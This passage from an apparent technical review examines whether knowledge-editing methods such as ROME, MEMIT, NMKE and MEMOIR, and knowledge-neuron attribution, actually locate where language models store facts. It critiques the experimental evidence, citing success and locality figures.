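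| Editor | Base model | Weights removed from the layer | Old answer preferred again | Same top answer as before the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| | Llama 3.2 3B | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
| | Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT | GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
| | Llama 3.2 3B | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
| | Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

Before masking, the edited models preferred the old answer in at most 7.2% of cases. The mask contains no information about any particular unseen fact, so the old answers must have remained somewhere in the model after the edits. When Holmov and colleagues applied the mask during editing, so that the edit could not use those weights, the success rate fell from 98% to 38%.

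They argue that the edited layer sends out an unusually strong signal, which later attention layers attend to, and that this drowns out the original fact. On GPT-2 XL, the original model's answer had an average probability of 0.045, whereas ROME's new answer averaged 0.87. This would help explain why edits made with these methods seldom change related facts.

The experiment is good evidence that ROME can change an answer without erasing the old one. It doesn't show where the old fact is stored, which could be in other layers or in the unchanged part of the edited layer. It covers only ROME and MEMIT. KnowledgeEditor tends to change query and key matrices, so its edits may similarly redirect attention and leave the stored information alone, but testing that would require the same experiment on a hypernetwork's edits.

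### Do knowledge neurons store facts?

Tracing and ROME work with whole layers. A more specific claim is that single neurons hold facts. A feed-forward layer can be written as a sum over its neurons,

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_i \sigma(k_i \cdot x)\, v_i,$$

where neuron $i$ becomes active when the input $x$ matches its key $k_i$, and then adds its value $v_i$ to the output. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021) proposes that some of these neurons express particular facts, such as that the capital of Ireland is Dublin. To find them, the method raises a neuron's activation from zero to its normal level and adds up the gradient of the correct answer's probability along the way. Neurons with a high total count as knowledge neurons.

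The supporting evidence is that the model expresses a fact more strongly when these neurons are more active. *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024) builds on this by using their activity to measure whether a model recalls a fact while reasoning. It assumes that a fact relies on the same neurons in every context.

Editing these neurons has worked badly, though. When Meng and colleagues tried it on GPT-2 XL, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the original one for 28.7% of CounterFact statements, compared with 22.2% without the edit. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) raises the separate objection that the same editing methods can also change how a model handles certain linguistic phenomena. It concludes that feed-forward weights hold complex patterns that don't amount to knowledge,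 and that the idea of knowledge neurons is at best an oversimplification.

*Darkness Visible* (2026) goes further and argues that these neurons direct information without storing it. The study repeated the 2021 method on 20 prompts in a layer with 3,072 neurons. Eight neurons ranked among the top 20 neurons for at least 16 of the prompts, although prompts about Paris and Jupiter should pick out different neurons if the neurons stored separate facts. On average, 7.3 of each prompt's top 20 belonged to a group of 27 neurons that the study had already identified as a routing circuit, compared with 0.18 expected by chance. Setting the top 20 to zero raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points, whereas removing a stored fact should have lowered it.

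This is a strong objection to treating a high attribution score as a sign of storage. It is weaker evidence about where facts are stored, because it covers few prompts and only one layer. That layer is probably the model's last, since the study labels it layer 11 and its width is typical of 12-layer models. By that layer, the model would already have retrieved any facts it looks up in the middle layers.

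### Sparse edits in 2025 and 2026

Some recent editors restrict their changes to a small part of the weights. *Edit Less, Achieve More* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents NMKE, which adds a neuron mask to AlphaEdit. For each batch of edits, NMKE scores how much each feed-forward neuron raises the probability of the target. It then selects neurons that raise it across many prompts (knowledge-general) and neurons that raise it strongly on at least one (knowledge-specific). The number selected depends on how evenly the scores are spread. The update changes only the selected neurons.

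The mask clearly helps with long sequences. The table shows results for zsRE edits made one at a time to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model:

| Edits | Editor | Success | Paraphrases | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | AlphaEdit | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| | NMKE | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| 5,000 | AlphaEdit | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| | NMKE | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.59 |

Liu and colleagues take their neuron analysis as a sign that knowledge is stored in a small set of neurons, but there are two reasons to doubt this. The mask keeps about 6,100 to 7,300 of the 14,336 feed-forward neurons in each edited layer, so the "sparse" set is roughly half of them. They also calculate the scores only in layers 4 to 8, to save memory, so they can't compare these layers with the others.

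Other selections of neurons also work. After 2,000 edits, the success rate was 0.75 using only the neurons in both groups and 0.85 using only those in one group. Liu and colleagues report no test with a random mask of the same size, so the gain could come from changing fewer weights, regardless of which ones. When they scaled each neuron's change by its score instead of switching neurons on or off, success after 2,000 edits was 0.72 and locality was 0.19, which suggests that leaving some neurons unchanged is important.

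Their test of what the neurons do can also be interpreted differently. Switching off the ten highest-scoring general neurons in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model cut its accuracy on college biology questions from 37.5% to 4.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The model had begun to produce brackets and stray symbols, so those neurons seem to be needed for writing any sensible answer, and the drop in accuracy is weak evidence about the model's knowledge of biology.

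*MEMOIR* (2025) also limits each edit to a few columns of a weight matrix, but chooses them in nearly the opposite way. It steers edits away from the most active features, because many prompts share them and later edits would interfere with earlier ones. The location of an edit therefore reflects the need to protect earlier edits, not a finding that the fact is stored there.

*SCAN* (2026) does try to find the fact, using graphs of how small features inside the model contribute to an answer. On 1,000 CounterFact cases in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 8B, the important features clustered in shallow layers and in middle-to-deep ones. About half of them were at the last token of the prompt. This spread is broader than the single middle region that Meng and colleagues emphasise, though their tracing also found strong effects at the end of the prompt.

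Sparsity can also come from a penalty. In *Capacity Allocation at the Source*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026) apply one to the target hidden state, the vector that a method like ROME tries to make a layer produce. Their $\ell_1$ penalty adds up the absolute sizes of the vector's entries, which pushes the unnecessary ones towards zero. They show that edits interfere more in the weights when their target vectors interfere more, so making the vectors sparser lets more edits coexist. Because the penalty causes the update to be concentrated, the update's pattern doesn't show where the model stored the old fact.
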